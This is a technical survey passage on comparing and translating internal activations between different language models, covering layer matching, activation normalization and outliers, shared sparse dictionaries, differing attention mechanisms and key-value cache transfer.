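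The feature map mattered at least as much as the layer map, so a low score in the table doesn't necessarily mean that a method chose the wrong layers. Command-V and the relative-depth baseline pair the same layers, but Command-V fits a separate linear regression for each pair of layers, while the baseline trains MATCHA's feature map on all the layers together. With about 1,000 prompts and at least 1,536 coordinates per activation, each of Command-V's regressions has more inputs than examples. Even so, Command-V had the highest recall of any method on seven of the 42 pairs. Removing the FF network from MATCHA lowered its average recall from 0.83 to 0.64, below the 0.72 that relative depth achieved with the network. Optimal transport's very low scores probably also come from its feature map, which reuses its neuron matching and can only average the source's neurons.

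The gains were smaller on a practical task, detecting wrong answers to trivia questions. The researchers trained linear probes on the target's activations, then applied the best probe to activations mapped from the source. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5. When mapping from shallower to deeper models, MATCHA reached 0.693 and relative depth 0.664. From deeper to shallower, the scores were 0.658 and 0.654, a difference smaller than MATCHA's variation between training runs (0.007). Optimal transport scored between 0.639 and 0.652 across the three groups despite its near-zero recall, so how often a method finds the right prompt is evidently a poor predictor of how well a probe will transfer. MATCHA without the FF network was the best method on 11 pairs, and the full version was best on nine.

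### Does the map need to change with the prompt?

MATCHA can use a different layer map for each prompt because its keys depend on the source's activations. Two versions trained with a fixed map had lower recall. The researchers suggest that the correspondence between layers may depend on the input.

Their own results give reason to doubt this. One of the fixed versions learns every weight freely, so it could have copied relative depth. Its average recall was 0.71, slightly below the 0.72 for relative depth. This suggests that it trained badly rather than that a fixed map is inadequate.

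A third variant averaged the trained MATCHA's layer maps over a set of validation prompts and used that average for every test prompt. It had the lowest reconstruction error of any method on 21 of the 42 pairs, compared with 15 for the full MATCHA, which would be unlikely if the right layers changed much from prompt to prompt. However, its recall was lower on most pairs and unstable on some. From Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen2.5-7B, recall averaged 0.747 with a standard deviation of 0.309 across three training runs. The feature map had been trained with varying layer weights, which may explain why a fixed average sometimes disrupted it.

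### A many-to-many correspondence, or just more information?

MATCHA's better predictions don't prove that each target layer corresponds to several source layers. To test this, the researchers kept only the source layers with the largest weights for each target layer. Keeping one source layer worked much worse than keeping several, and keeping all of them worked best. However, they removed layers after training, when the feature map had already learned to work with blends, so a single layer was an unfamiliar kind of input. A fairer test would train a map from the start to select one source layer per target layer. The closest comparison available is pairing by relative depth, but there the source layer is set by depth instead of learned.

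Combining several source layers can also help for reasons unrelated to correspondence. Averaging neighbouring layers may cancel out noise. It can also make up for rounding. For example, layer 16 of the DeepSeek model falls at 10.67 on GPT-OSS-20B's scale, between two layers. When the source model is shallower, matching by relative depth pairs several target layers with the same source layer. With a shared feature map, those target layers get identical predictions apart from a rescaling, while MATCHA can give each of them a different blend. These repeated pairings can't explain most of MATCHA's lead in recall, which was nearly as large between models of equal depth.

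One baseline suggests that access to all of the source's layers accounts for much of MATCHA's accuracy, even without a layer map. This baseline was an ordinary neural network that received all the layers at once. With Llama-3.2-1B as the source, its validation error was within 3% of MATCHA's for all six targets. It did worse with most larger sources, probably because it had far more inputs to fit from the same 1,000 prompts.

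The learned maps still give some evidence of a real correspondence. The weights can't be negative, so MATCHA can't subtract one layer from another to isolate what the layers between them added. Nothing in the loss favours layers at similar relative depth, yet most of the weight ended up in a band around the line of equal relative depth. The width of the band is harder to interpret. If layers 17 and 18 have nearly the same activations, moving weight between them barely changes the prediction, so training does little to favour a narrow band over a wide one.

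A useful control would be to apply MATCHA to two training runs of the same architecture that differ only in their random starting weights. Layer 18 of one run should correspond mainly to layer 18 of the other. If the map still spread its weight over a band of the same width, the bands between different models would be weak evidence of many-to-many correspondence.

MATCHA also used only the last token of each prompt, after adding the chat template. The best layers to pair could be different for tokens in the middle of a web page, which make up much of a crosscoder's training data. No model in the test had more than 8 billion parameters or used a mixture of experts. Pairs involving Gemma had less clear maps than the others and scored lower.

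### How deep should the pair be?

Two well-matched layers can still be a poor choice if they are at the wrong depth for the question. Ognev and colleagues decoded each model's latents into the other models' spaces. The fraction of variance explained averaged 0.652 at mid depth (layer 14 of Qwen3, layer 8 of Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, and layer 13 of Gemma 3) and 0.602 at about 85% depth.

This comparison used a smaller dataset than their main experiment. With five times as much data, longer training and some other changes, the later layers reached 0.749, so depth had a smaller effect than the training setup. They did not tune the depth for the main experiment and list this as a limitation. The score also depends on how easy a layer's activations are to reconstruct in general, so greater similarity between the models may not fully explain the advantage at mid depth.

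The most useful depth can also differ between models. In the trivia test, the researchers also let each transfer use the target layer whose probe worked best on the mapped activations. With MATCHA, this was always one of layers 14 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B, about halfway through its 32 layers, and one of layers 24 to 27 in Qwen2.5-3B, 67% to 75% of the way through. Matching by relative depth would pair Llama's layer 16 with Qwen's layer 18, well before Qwen's best layers. This evidence covers only one kind of information at one token position, but it may help explain why terminal alignment, which picks later layers in the deeper model, worked better from Qwen2.5-3B to Gemma.

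Relative depth is therefore better for choosing a range of layers to test than for choosing a single layer. For layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B, one could record the DeepSeek model's activations at layers 14 to 22 on a small sample of text, fit the same kind of regularized linear map from each, and compare the errors on held-out text. The chosen layer's error should be lower than the others by more than the variation between samples. If several layers do about equally well, the choice among them probably matters little for how well the activations match, and the researcher can pick the one where the concept of interest is most readable.

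## How are differences in width and activation size handled?

GPT-OSS-20B's activations have 2,880 coordinates and the DeepSeek model's have 4,096. The two sets of coordinates have no common order, so padding the shorter vector with zeros and subtracting would give a meaningless result. Ognev and colleagues matched each coordinate of one model's residual stream with the best-correlated coordinate of another's, but the median correlation was only 0.14. Whatever the models have in common is spread over many coordinates, so a comparison needs a function that combines coordinates.

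### Connecting spaces of different width

Researchers usually fit a linear map $W$ by least squares, which works for any two widths. They often use ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights, $\alpha \|W\|_F^2$, to the squared error, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) does. Many directions in A's space vary very little, and without the penalty, least squares can give them huge weights to fit noise. Researchers choose the $\alpha$ that works best on held-out text.

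A stricter option is to allow only a rotation, which keeps all lengths and angles. Finding the best rotation is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which requires equal widths. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists this requirement as a serious limitation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* partly avoids it by using a matrix that is as close to a rotation as the widths allow. Going from 2,880 to 4,096 dimensions, the matrix places the smaller space inside the larger one without distortion, but in the other direction it has to discard 1,216 dimensions. The matrix also can't lengthen vectors to match the other model, so any difference in scale needs a separate correction.

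How much worse a rotation performs than a ridge map depends on the task. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) steered one model with vectors mapped from another, and in one setting a rotation kept 85% of the ridge map's effect. That setting favoured the rotation because the best ridge penalty was large, which stops the ridge map from correcting for unequal variance in the source. When Ognev and colleagues mapped whole activations, the rotation did worse than ridge throughout.

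Crosscoders give each model its own encoder into a shared set of latents and its own decoder out of them, so no single model's space has to be the target. This handles differences in width but not in activation size.

### Balancing the two models in the loss

A crosscoder's loss adds up squared errors from both models. If model A's activations are five times as long as model B's, the same relative error adds 25 times as much to the loss for A, and training will use most of the dictionary to reconstruct A's activations. *ChronoLens* (2026), which trains crosscoders on text from different languages and periods, normalizes its activations for this reason.

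Jiralerspong and Bricken multiply all of a model's activations by one constant, chosen so that their median norm (length) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}} = \sqrt{\frac{4096 + 2880}{2}} \approx 59$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the median norms were 590 in GPT-OSS-20B and 118 in the DeepSeek model. The constants would then be 0.1 and 0.5. For Llama and Qwen, which both have a width of 4,096, the target is 64.

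Both models use the same target so that they contribute about equally to the squared length. Scaling each model to the square root of its own width would instead give median norms of about 54 and 64, and the wider model would contribute 59%. Even with a shared target, the contributions may not be exactly balanced. The norm measures distance from zero, but the decoder's bias can absorb whatever is constant across all activations, so two models with the same median norm can differ in how much is left to explain.

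Without normalization, a difference in activation scale could also make a shared latent look exclusive to one model. If one model's activations are five times as long as the other's, a perfectly shared latent's decoder vector must also be five times as long for that model, so its relative decoder norm is 5/6, or 0.83. This is close to the average of 0.89 for the most Llama-leaning latents in the standard crosscoder.

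### Outliers and where they come from

Scaling by a single constant per model leaves outliers just as large relative to other vectors. In Qwen, outliers reached ten times the median norm, especially at the first token. Such a vector has 100 times the squared length of a typical one, so in a batch of 2,048 pairs, about 20 of them would weigh as much as all the others together. This is why Jiralerspong and Bricken exclude vectors above twice the batch's median norm from the loss. Normalizing by the median instead of the mean also helps, because a few extreme vectors barely change the median.

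The likely source is a side effect of attention. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no token holds useful information for that head. In that case, most models learn to put the weight on a token that contributes almost nothing to the output, usually the first. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

Sink tokens often have massive activations, which are very large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream. Before each attention step, the model divides the vector by its size. If one or two coordinates dominate, the result is nearly the same whatever the text is, which gives later tokens a fixed target to attend to. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces this process in Llama and Qwen models and finds massive activations only in intermediate layers, where crosscoder studies usually take their data. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them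 All* (2026), massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction, so choosing the layer just before or after could add or remove them. Sinks and massive activations usually occur together, but *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that they need not be the same thing.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang et al., 2026) reports values above 1,000 in two coordinates at the first token of Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger relative of Qwen3-8B. These sizes are consistent with what Jiralerspong and Bricken saw. In a vector of width 4,096, one coordinate at 640 times the typical size makes the vector about ten times as long.

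Qiu and colleagues found no massive activations in GPT-OSS, which has a learned substitute for sink tokens. A crosscoder that had to reconstruct the DeepSeek model's massive activations could therefore use latents specific to that model to represent them. These latents would reflect a real difference between the models, but not one in what they have learned about the world. GPT-OSS still has milder outliers, in a few fixed coordinates that are larger than the others at nearly every token. A norm cutoff can't remove these because they are part of the typical vector.

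Qiu and colleagues also show that outliers can matter for training, which diverged when they capped a model's activations at 100. Leaving outliers out of a crosscoder's loss is harmless by comparison, because the language model still computes them.

### How outliers inflate the scores

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what happens when a dictionary has to reconstruct these vectors. In the middle layers of ten models, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. If $w_1$ is that direction's share and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

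$$\frac{\text{unexplained share of the remaining variance}}{\text{unexplained share of all variance}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

If the dominant direction holds 97% of the variance ($w_1 = 0.97$), a dictionary that misses 1% of the total variance misses 33% of the variance outside that direction. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder for Llama and Qwen explained 81.7% of the variance. This score is probably not inflated in the same way, because a score dominated by one direction would be much closer to 100%.

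Dropping the first token is a common precaution, but it doesn't always work. It reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. A norm cutoff removes outliers at any position. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median on published Qwen dictionaries. Each removed about 0.8% of activations and almost closed the gap between the two scores. A cutoff of twice the median is stricter, so it should remove the same outliers, and possibly some ordinary activations with large norms.

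Their own remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. They also tested this on crosscoders, using four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, such as two layers or two stages of training. In standard crosscoders, only about 3% of the 50 most important latents reappeared after retraining from a different random start. That rose to between 83% and 93% when the direction was removed from both inputs. Giving each input its own scale left the figure at 2% to 3%, so scaling does not remove the need to deal with outliers. However, all four pairs came from one model, and the crosscoder comparison did not include a norm cutoff.

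### One dictionary with balanced votes

Activations can differ greatly in scale between models even without outliers. At the layers Ognev and colleagues used, no activation was more than eight times the median size for its model, yet the median norms of their four models differed by three orders of magnitude. Their method, SharedSAE, handles these differences in scale when the models jointly select latents.

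Each model $m$ has its own encoder, which turns its activation (2,048 numbers for three of the models, 1,152 for Gemma 3) into scores for the same 32,768 latents:

$$a_m = \operatorname{ReLU}\left(W_e^m (x_m - b_m) + b_e^m\right)$$

The scores act as votes. SharedSAE divides each model's votes by their overall length, adds them up and keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals:

$$I = \operatorname{TopK}_{128}\left(\sum_{m=1}^{4} \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\right)$$

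Suppose two models each have scores for three latents, and only the latent with the highest total is kept. Model A's scores are (40, 30, 0) and model B's are (0, 0.3, 0.4). The raw totals are (40, 30.3, 0.4), so the first latent is kept, even though its score in B is 0. Dividing each model's scores by the length of its score vector, 50 for A and 0.5 for B, gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The totals are then (0.8, 1.2, 0.8), which selects the second latent, the only one that both models use.

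Normalization affects only which latents are selected. Each model's decoder then reconstructs that model's activation from the model's original, unnormalized scores for those latents. The loss divides each reconstruction error by the activation's squared length, so large activations don't dominate the loss either.

A second part of the loss makes the latents interchangeable. SharedSAE takes one model's scores, rescales them to the length of another model's scores, and uses the second model's decoder to reconstruct the second model's activation from them. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four. This prepares each encoder to work alone, so that someone analysing one model later doesn't have to run the other three.

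Ognev and colleagues tested these choices in a smaller setup. The first four columns of numbers show each model's share of the vote, and the last shows the average reconstruction score relative to separate dictionaries.

| | Qwen3 | Llama 3.2 | OLMo 2 | Gemma 3 | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw votes | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.919 |
| Inputs scaled to equal size | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.925 |
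| Normalized votes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.930 |

With raw votes, Gemma's votes determined nearly all the selected latents. Scaling the inputs first, the standard remedy, made Gemma's votes the weakest of the four models'. Reconstruction, shown in the last column, barely changes, so a researcher who looked only at that would not notice that one model was determining the selection for all four.

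In the running example, Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder scales the inputs, then selects latents from the average of the two encoders' outputs without first normalizing those outputs. One model could therefore have more influence over which shared latents are active, even with equal median norms. Computing each encoder's share of the average would show whether this happens and would take little compute.

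The other ablations had clearer effects. When all four models always selected latents together in training, Gemma's reconstruction score when selecting alone was 0.155, compared with 0.727 when a single model made the selection half the time. Without the loss for reconstructing one model from another, each model reconstructed itself about as well as before, but the score for reconstruction across models fell from 0.602 to 0.042. Sharing a list of latents evidently doesn't make their values transferable between models without training for that specifically.

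The rescaling step uses the length of the target model's own scores at each position, which a method that predicts one model from another wouldn't normally have. When one learned constant per model replaced this length, the score for decoding across models fell from 0.602 to 0.545. The shared dictionary explained 72.6% of the target's variance on average, compared with 61.0% for a direct linear map using ridge regression. The extra information probably accounts for part of that lead but not all of it.

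In the full experiment, Ognev and colleagues trained every method until its score levelled off. These are the fractions of variance explained:

| | Gemma 3 | Average of the other three | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dictionaries | 0.868 | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| SharedSAE, one model selecting | 0.821 | 0.798 | 0.803 |
| USAE | 0.787 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| SPARC, all models selecting | 0.631 | 0.766 | 0.732 |
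| SPARC, one model selecting | 0.251 | 0.734 | 0.613 |
| Crosscoder | 0.233 | 0.687 | 0.574 |

SharedSAE kept 96.6% of what the separate dictionaries explained. USAE and SPARC are earlier shared dictionaries, first built for vision and multimodal models. USAE has one random model select the latents for each batch, so it never adds votes of different sizes, and it worked on Gemma without problems. SPARC scales every activation to length 1 and then adds the models' raw votes.

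The evidence that scale caused both collapses on Gemma is mixed. SPARC's votes were fairly even, with each model holding between 21% and 28% of the vote. It scored very low when Gemma selected alone, and SharedSAE failed in the same way when it trained without single voters. The lack of single-voter training therefore explains SPARC's collapse at least as well as scale does. For the crosscoder, an uneven vote is a plausible cause, but no ablation isolates it.

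SharedSAE can also be extended to a new model later. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained only the new model's encoder, decoder and biases. They tested this by leaving out each of the four models in turn and then adding it back. After less than an hour of training on one processor, the added model reached, on average, about 98% of the score of a separate dictionary for that model.

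### A common space that new models can join

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, August 2026) introduces a similar interface without a sparse dictionary. This interface, the Universal Activation Bus, is a common space of 3,072 dimensions. Each model has one linear map into the space and one out of it, and a pair of small networks shared by all the models organizes the space.

Before the maps, the Bus normalizes each model's activations more thoroughly than a single constant can:

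$$N_m(h) = W_m\,\frac{h - \mu_m}{\sigma_m}$$

Subtracting the mean $\mu_m$ and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma_m$ puts every coordinate on the same scale. The matrix $W_m$ then "whitens" the result, which removes correlations and gives nearly every direction about the same variance. A direction with massive activations then has little more weight than any other. Delisle and Tan found that whitening on Qwen-2.5-7B reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 39%, about as much as removing that direction did. However, total error more than doubled.

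Kim and colleagues trained the Bus on activations from halfway through Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, taken at points in the text where all four tokenizers end a token. The loss trains the Bus to reconstruct each model's activations both from themselves and from the other models' activations, and to make the four vectors for the same text more similar.

They then froze everything and added OLMo-2-7B by fitting only its two maps. The targets were OLMo's own activations and the average position of the four original models in the common space. To test the result, they took a text's vector from one model and looked for its nearest neighbour among 3,600 vectors from another. The neighbour came from the same text in at least 99.6% of cases. Reaching this accuracy with OLMo took 10,000 unlabelled text positions, while 3,000 gave 88% to 89%.

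Reconstruction was much worse for wide models. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because the common space is narrower than these models, and arithmetic supports their explanation. The map out of the Bus can produce variation in at most 3,072 directions, which after whitening can hold only about 3,072/$d$ of the variance of a model of width $d$.

| Model added later | Width | 3,072 / width | Variance explained |
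|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.857 | 0.833 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 0.750 | 0.734 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.750 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.750 | 0.731 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 0.600 | 0.591 |

All five are close to the ceiling, so a wider Bus would probably remove most of the loss. The lost directions may not matter much, because whitening counts a nearly constant direction as heavily as an important one. Replacing OLMo's activations with their reconstructions raised its prediction loss by only 0.043 nats. Because of the whitening, these scores can't be compared with SharedSAE's.

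Linear probes built in the common space worked almost as well on OLMo as on the original models, without retraining. Across nine properties of a text, such as toxicity or sentiment, their average AUC was 0.966 on the original models and 0.959 on OLMo. Kim and colleagues also passed activations to an existing tool that describes Qwen2.5-7B's activations in words. A classifier that predicted the property from the description was right 95% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B itself and 85% for OLMo. Nearly all of the drop came from sentiment, where the classifier recognized only 6% of OLMo's cases.

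In one test, a translated activation from one model was inserted into the middle of another, which then finished the computation. The second model chose the same next token as it normally would 72% to 88% of the time, while the two models agreed 59% to 67% of the time when run separately. The test is lenient because the second model kept its own activations at all earlier positions.

These results apply only to models that passed a screening test. Kim and colleagues fitted a ridge map from each candidate to Llama-3.2-3B and kept those for which the nearest neighbour came from the right text more than half the time. The models they kept scored at least 98.6%. They left out Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Phi-3.5-mini, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B, which all scored below 5%.

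A gap that wide, with nothing in between, looks more like a specific fault than a gradual difference between models. Outliers or slightly misplaced token positions could cause it, but neither has been tested. The whole Gemma family is unlikely to be incompatible, since a smaller Gemma 3 model worked well in SharedSAE.

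## What changes when the attention mechanisms differ?

Every layer in the DeepSeek model can attend to the whole text so far, but every other layer in GPT-OSS-20B attends only to the latest 128 tokens. Some newer models replace ordinary attention in most of their layers. Researchers can still pair residual-stream vectors despite these differences, but matching anything inside the attention step is much harder.

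### How the mechanisms differ

In full attention, each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. For token $t$, it compares the query with the keys of all tokens up to $t$ and uses the results to weight their values:

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_h}}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d_h}}}$$

Here $d_h$ is the head's dimension. Grouped-query attention uses the same formula, but several heads share keys and values. A sliding window limits the sums to the most recent tokens.

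Linear attention, in its simplest form, drops the exponential and the division. The sum then simplifies:

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} (q_t \cdot k_s)\, v_s = S_t\, q_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

The layer no longer needs the individual keys and values, only the running matrix $S_t$. Practical versions add gates that gradually reduce the contribution of old content. State-space models such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size state from token to token and update it by a learned rule.

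| Mechanism | Earlier text a layer can use | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | All of it | A key and a value per head and token |
| Grouped-query attention | All of it | A key and a value per group of heads and token |
| Sliding window | The most recent tokens | Keys and values for those tokens |
| Linear attention | A running summary | One matrix per head |
| State-space model | A running summary | One state per layer |

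With a head dimension of 128, $S_t$ has 16,384 entries however long the text is. Full attention stores 256 numbers per token for the same head, so it needs more memory after 64 tokens.

### A transformer and a state-space model

A Mamba layer has no separate attention and feed-forward steps. It combines what it reads from its state, $s_i$, with a gate, $g_i$, and adds the result to a running vector:

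$$r_i^{\ell} = r_i^{\ell-1} + W_o^{\ell}\left(s_i^{\ell} \circ g_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. This has the same form as a transformer's residual stream, with one vector per token and layer, so a researcher can collect pairs in the usual way. But Mamba has no attention heads and no close equivalent of feed-forward neurons, so methods that match those parts don't apply.

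*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a small transformer. Both models have a width of 768, use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same dataset, but Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 latents on each layer and ran a million tokens through both models. For each Pythia latent, they found the Mamba latent, at any layer, whose activity correlated best with it. They repeated the search with two controls.

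| Compared with Pythia's latents | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| Retrained autoencoders on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model with a different random seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Switching to Mamba lowered the average by only 0.02 more than a new random seed did, but individual neurons showed almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba. The 0.02 gap may be slightly too small, because Mamba's 24 layers contain twice as many candidates as the second Pythia's 12, and having more candidates makes it easier to find a close match.

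Latents with correlations near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark. These matches were the least surprising, because two models with the same tokenizer are likely to share such latents. Most pairs of more complex latents had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues got similar but slightly lower correlations with RWKV-169M, another model that carries a state instead of using standard attention.

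Relative depth predicted matching layers fairly well. The best match for a latent in Pythia's layer $\ell$ was usually near Mamba's layer $2\ell$. The search from Mamba to Pythia showed a small shift. Mamba's first seven layers matched mostly Pythia's first three, which correspond to Mamba's first six by relative depth. The researchers attribute this shift to Mamba having more layers dominated by simple latents.

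Both transformers and Mamba can continue a repeated pattern, predicting B after "A B … A". Transformers typically do this with two attention heads. One copies information about each token to the position after it, and the other uses that information to find the earlier A and copy what followed. In Mamba, a short convolution (a step that mixes a few neighbouring tokens) combines A and B, and the state at layer 17 carries the result forward. Replacing that state with one from a text with a different B lowered the model's score for the original B by 8 to 10 points, whereas the same change at layer 20 lowered it by at most about 2.

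The information entered Mamba's state one token after B, so pairing Mamba's state with a transformer's keys and values at the same token could be off by one position. The residual stream doesn't have this problem, because the vector at B represents B from the first layer on.

### Adding a hybrid model to an existing dictionary

In 2026, Ognev and colleagues tested a newer and larger model, Qwen3.5-2B, which uses linear attention in three of every four blocks. They added it to the frozen SharedSAE dictionary of their four transformers, training only the parts specific to the new model. With latents selected using Qwen3.5 alone, the fraction of variance explained was 0.779, about 97% of the score of the model's own separate dictionary. Hunyuan-1.8B, an ordinary transformer from Tencent, reached 101% of its own dictionary's score in the same test, so the hybrid design lowered the relative score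 by a few percentage points at most.

The training procedure mattered far more. If the original four models always selected the latents during training, Qwen3.5 scored only 0.349 when selecting alone. The 97% result required letting Qwen3.5 select alone in half of the training steps.

This is good evidence that linear attention doesn't prevent a shared dictionary, but similar training data may have contributed to the result. Qwen3-1.7B was one of the four original models, and it probably shares much of its training data with Qwen3.5, which comes from the same developer. Training the dictionary without any Qwen model would be a cleaner test. A quarter of Qwen3.5's blocks still use standard attention, so a pure state-space model would be a harder test.

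Good reconstruction, like similar geometry, doesn't show that two models compute alike. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each labelled latent reflected its input and how it affected the output. Even among the original four transformers, these scores agreed only moderately across pairs of models, with average correlations of 0.52 for the input scores and 0.48 for the output scores. The comparison did not include Qwen3.5.

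### Why key-value caches are harder to match

Key-value caches depend on the details of attention in a way the residual stream doesn't. GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model both have eight key-value heads per layer, but each head has 64 dimensions in GPT-OSS-20B and 128 in the DeepSeek model. Across all layers, the cache holds 24,576 numbers per token in the first and 73,728 in the second.

Even when two models have the same number of attention heads, the third head of one has no special relation to the third head of the other. Yun and colleagues join the keys of all heads into one vector and map it with a single matrix, so every receiving head can draw on every sending head. They do the same for the values. When they mapped from Ministral-3-14B to Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, was 63% with the heads joined and 27% with each head mapped separately.

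A joint map can also connect models with different numbers of heads, but the experiments hardly test this. The reported map sizes imply that all three models store 1,024 key coordinates per token and layer.

Position encoding adds another complication. Many current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R(\phi)$ is a rotation by $\phi$, and $\theta$ is the rotation speed for one pair of coordinates, then

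$$\left(R(t\theta)\,q_t\right) \cdot \left(R(s\theta)\,k_s\right) = q_t \cdot R\big((s-t)\theta\big)\,k_s$$

The dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key depends on the tokens' positions only through the distance between them. But the rotated key depends on its token's absolute position, and two tokenizers often put the same text at different positions.

In "The wall fell in 1989.", the year ends at token 5 in model A and token 6 in model B. Suppose both models compute the unrotated key $(1, 0)$ for a pair of coordinates that rotates by one radian per token. After rotation, A's key is $(0.28, -0.96)$ and B's is $(0.96, -0.28)$, which are 57 degrees apart even though the content is identical. In a longer text, the gap between the two models' token positions changes, so no fixed matrix can correct for the difference in rotation.

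Yun and colleagues therefore take the sender's keys before rotation, map them, and then rotate them using the receiver's RoPE settings and position numbers. If a cache already contains rotated keys, one can first undo the rotation by turning each key back through the same angle. Some models also normalize the length of each key, which one can't undo from the cache alone, so the method takes the keys before that step too. Values don't need these adjustments because RoPE doesn't rotate them.

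### What cache transfer has achieved

In Cache-to-Cache (Fu et al., October 2025), a small network computes a correction from both models' caches and adds it to the receiver's cache. The network reweights the correction for each attention head, and a learned gate can switch the correction off at any layer. The network is trained to improve the receiver's next-token predictions, while both language models stay frozen.

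The receiver in the main experiments was Qwen3-0.6B. These are its average scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B alone | 37.0% |
| Finetuned, with no second model | 41.5% |
| Own cache replaced by Qwen2.5-0.5B's converted cache | 20.7% |
| Cache-to-Cache with Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.0% |
| Cache-to-Cache with a copy of Qwen3-0.6B | 46.4% |

Replacing the cache outright gave a score below the 25% expected from guessing. The full method gained 11 points, but a copy of the receiver provided 9.5 of those points without any knowledge from another model. The gain is therefore weak evidence of how well the two models' caches correspond.

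HeteroFold, the method of Yun and colleagues, does replace the cache, so it tests the conversion more directly. When the researchers converted keys and values from Ministral-3-14B to Llama-3.1-8B with ridge regression, accuracy on GSM8K was only 5%. They then used a map that gives the converted vectors the same mean and covariance as the receiver's own:

$$\hat{y} = \mu_Y + (z - \mu_Z)\, \Sigma_Z^{-1/2}\, R\, \Sigma_Y^{1/2}$$

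Here $z$ is the rescaled sender vector, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the means and covariances of the sender's ($Z$) and receiver's ($Y$) vectors, and $R$ is the matrix that best aligns the two after whitening. GSM8K accuracy rose to 63%.

A likely reason is that regression predictions vary less than the real values. If a map explains half of the variance in attention scores, the standard deviation of its predictions is only about 0.71 times that of the real scores. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 8 and 1,000 others have a score of 0. The relevant token gets 75% of the attention. If its score shrinks to about 5.7, it gets only 22%. The effect would be worst in long texts, which contain many irrelevant tokens.

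A final training step adjusts the keys to reproduce the receiver's attention weights and the values to reproduce its attention outputs. On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from long passages, this raised the score from 41 to 50, but it barely changed GSM8K accuracy.

The table shows scores with HeteroFold's converted cache before the slash and with the receiver's own cache after it. Qasper and QuALITY are benchmarks for answering questions about long documents.

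| Sender → receiver | GSM8K | Qasper | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B → Qwen3-4B | 89.2 / 90.1 | 42.0 / 43.1 | 75.6 / 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → Qwen3-4B | 70.7 / 90.1 | 36.0 / 43.1 | 62.9 / 70.6 |
| Ministral-3-14B → Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 / 85.7 | 33.7 / 44.6 | 79.0 / 75.1 |
| Qwen3-4B → Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1 / 85.7 | 29.1 / 44.6 | 62.9 / 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → Ministral-3-14B | 72.3 / 94.7 | 21.6 / 45.6 | 72.1 / 83.3 |
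| Qwen3-4B → Ministral-3-14B | 77.3 / 94.7 | 20.6 / 45.6 | 66.3 / 83.3 |

Transfer quality depends on the pair and the direction. Two of the QuALITY scores are higher with the converted cache than with the receiver's own. Ministral-3-14B is the sender in both cases, and its cache probably contains some results of its own processing of the question. A high score can therefore mean that the converted cache carries the sender's answer, not that it resembles the cache the receiver would have computed.

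Asking the receiver to repeat the question is a stricter test of what the cache contains. With HeteroFold, Llama-3.1-8B repeated only 16 of 100 GSM8K questions exactly from Ministral-3-14B's converted cache, although word overlap averaged 83%. It repeated all 100 when it processed the text itself.

In *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) use several translation networks and a router that chooses among them for each token. They translate the cache for a block of layers, then run the target model on the result to rebuild the target's context cache. Part of the training loss penalizes differences between this run and the target's normal processing of the same text.

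In translation from GPT-2 to GPT-2, the loss was lowest when the six-layer block was in the middle of the network. Errors introduced early can grow as they pass through many layers, and few layers remain to correct errors introduced late.

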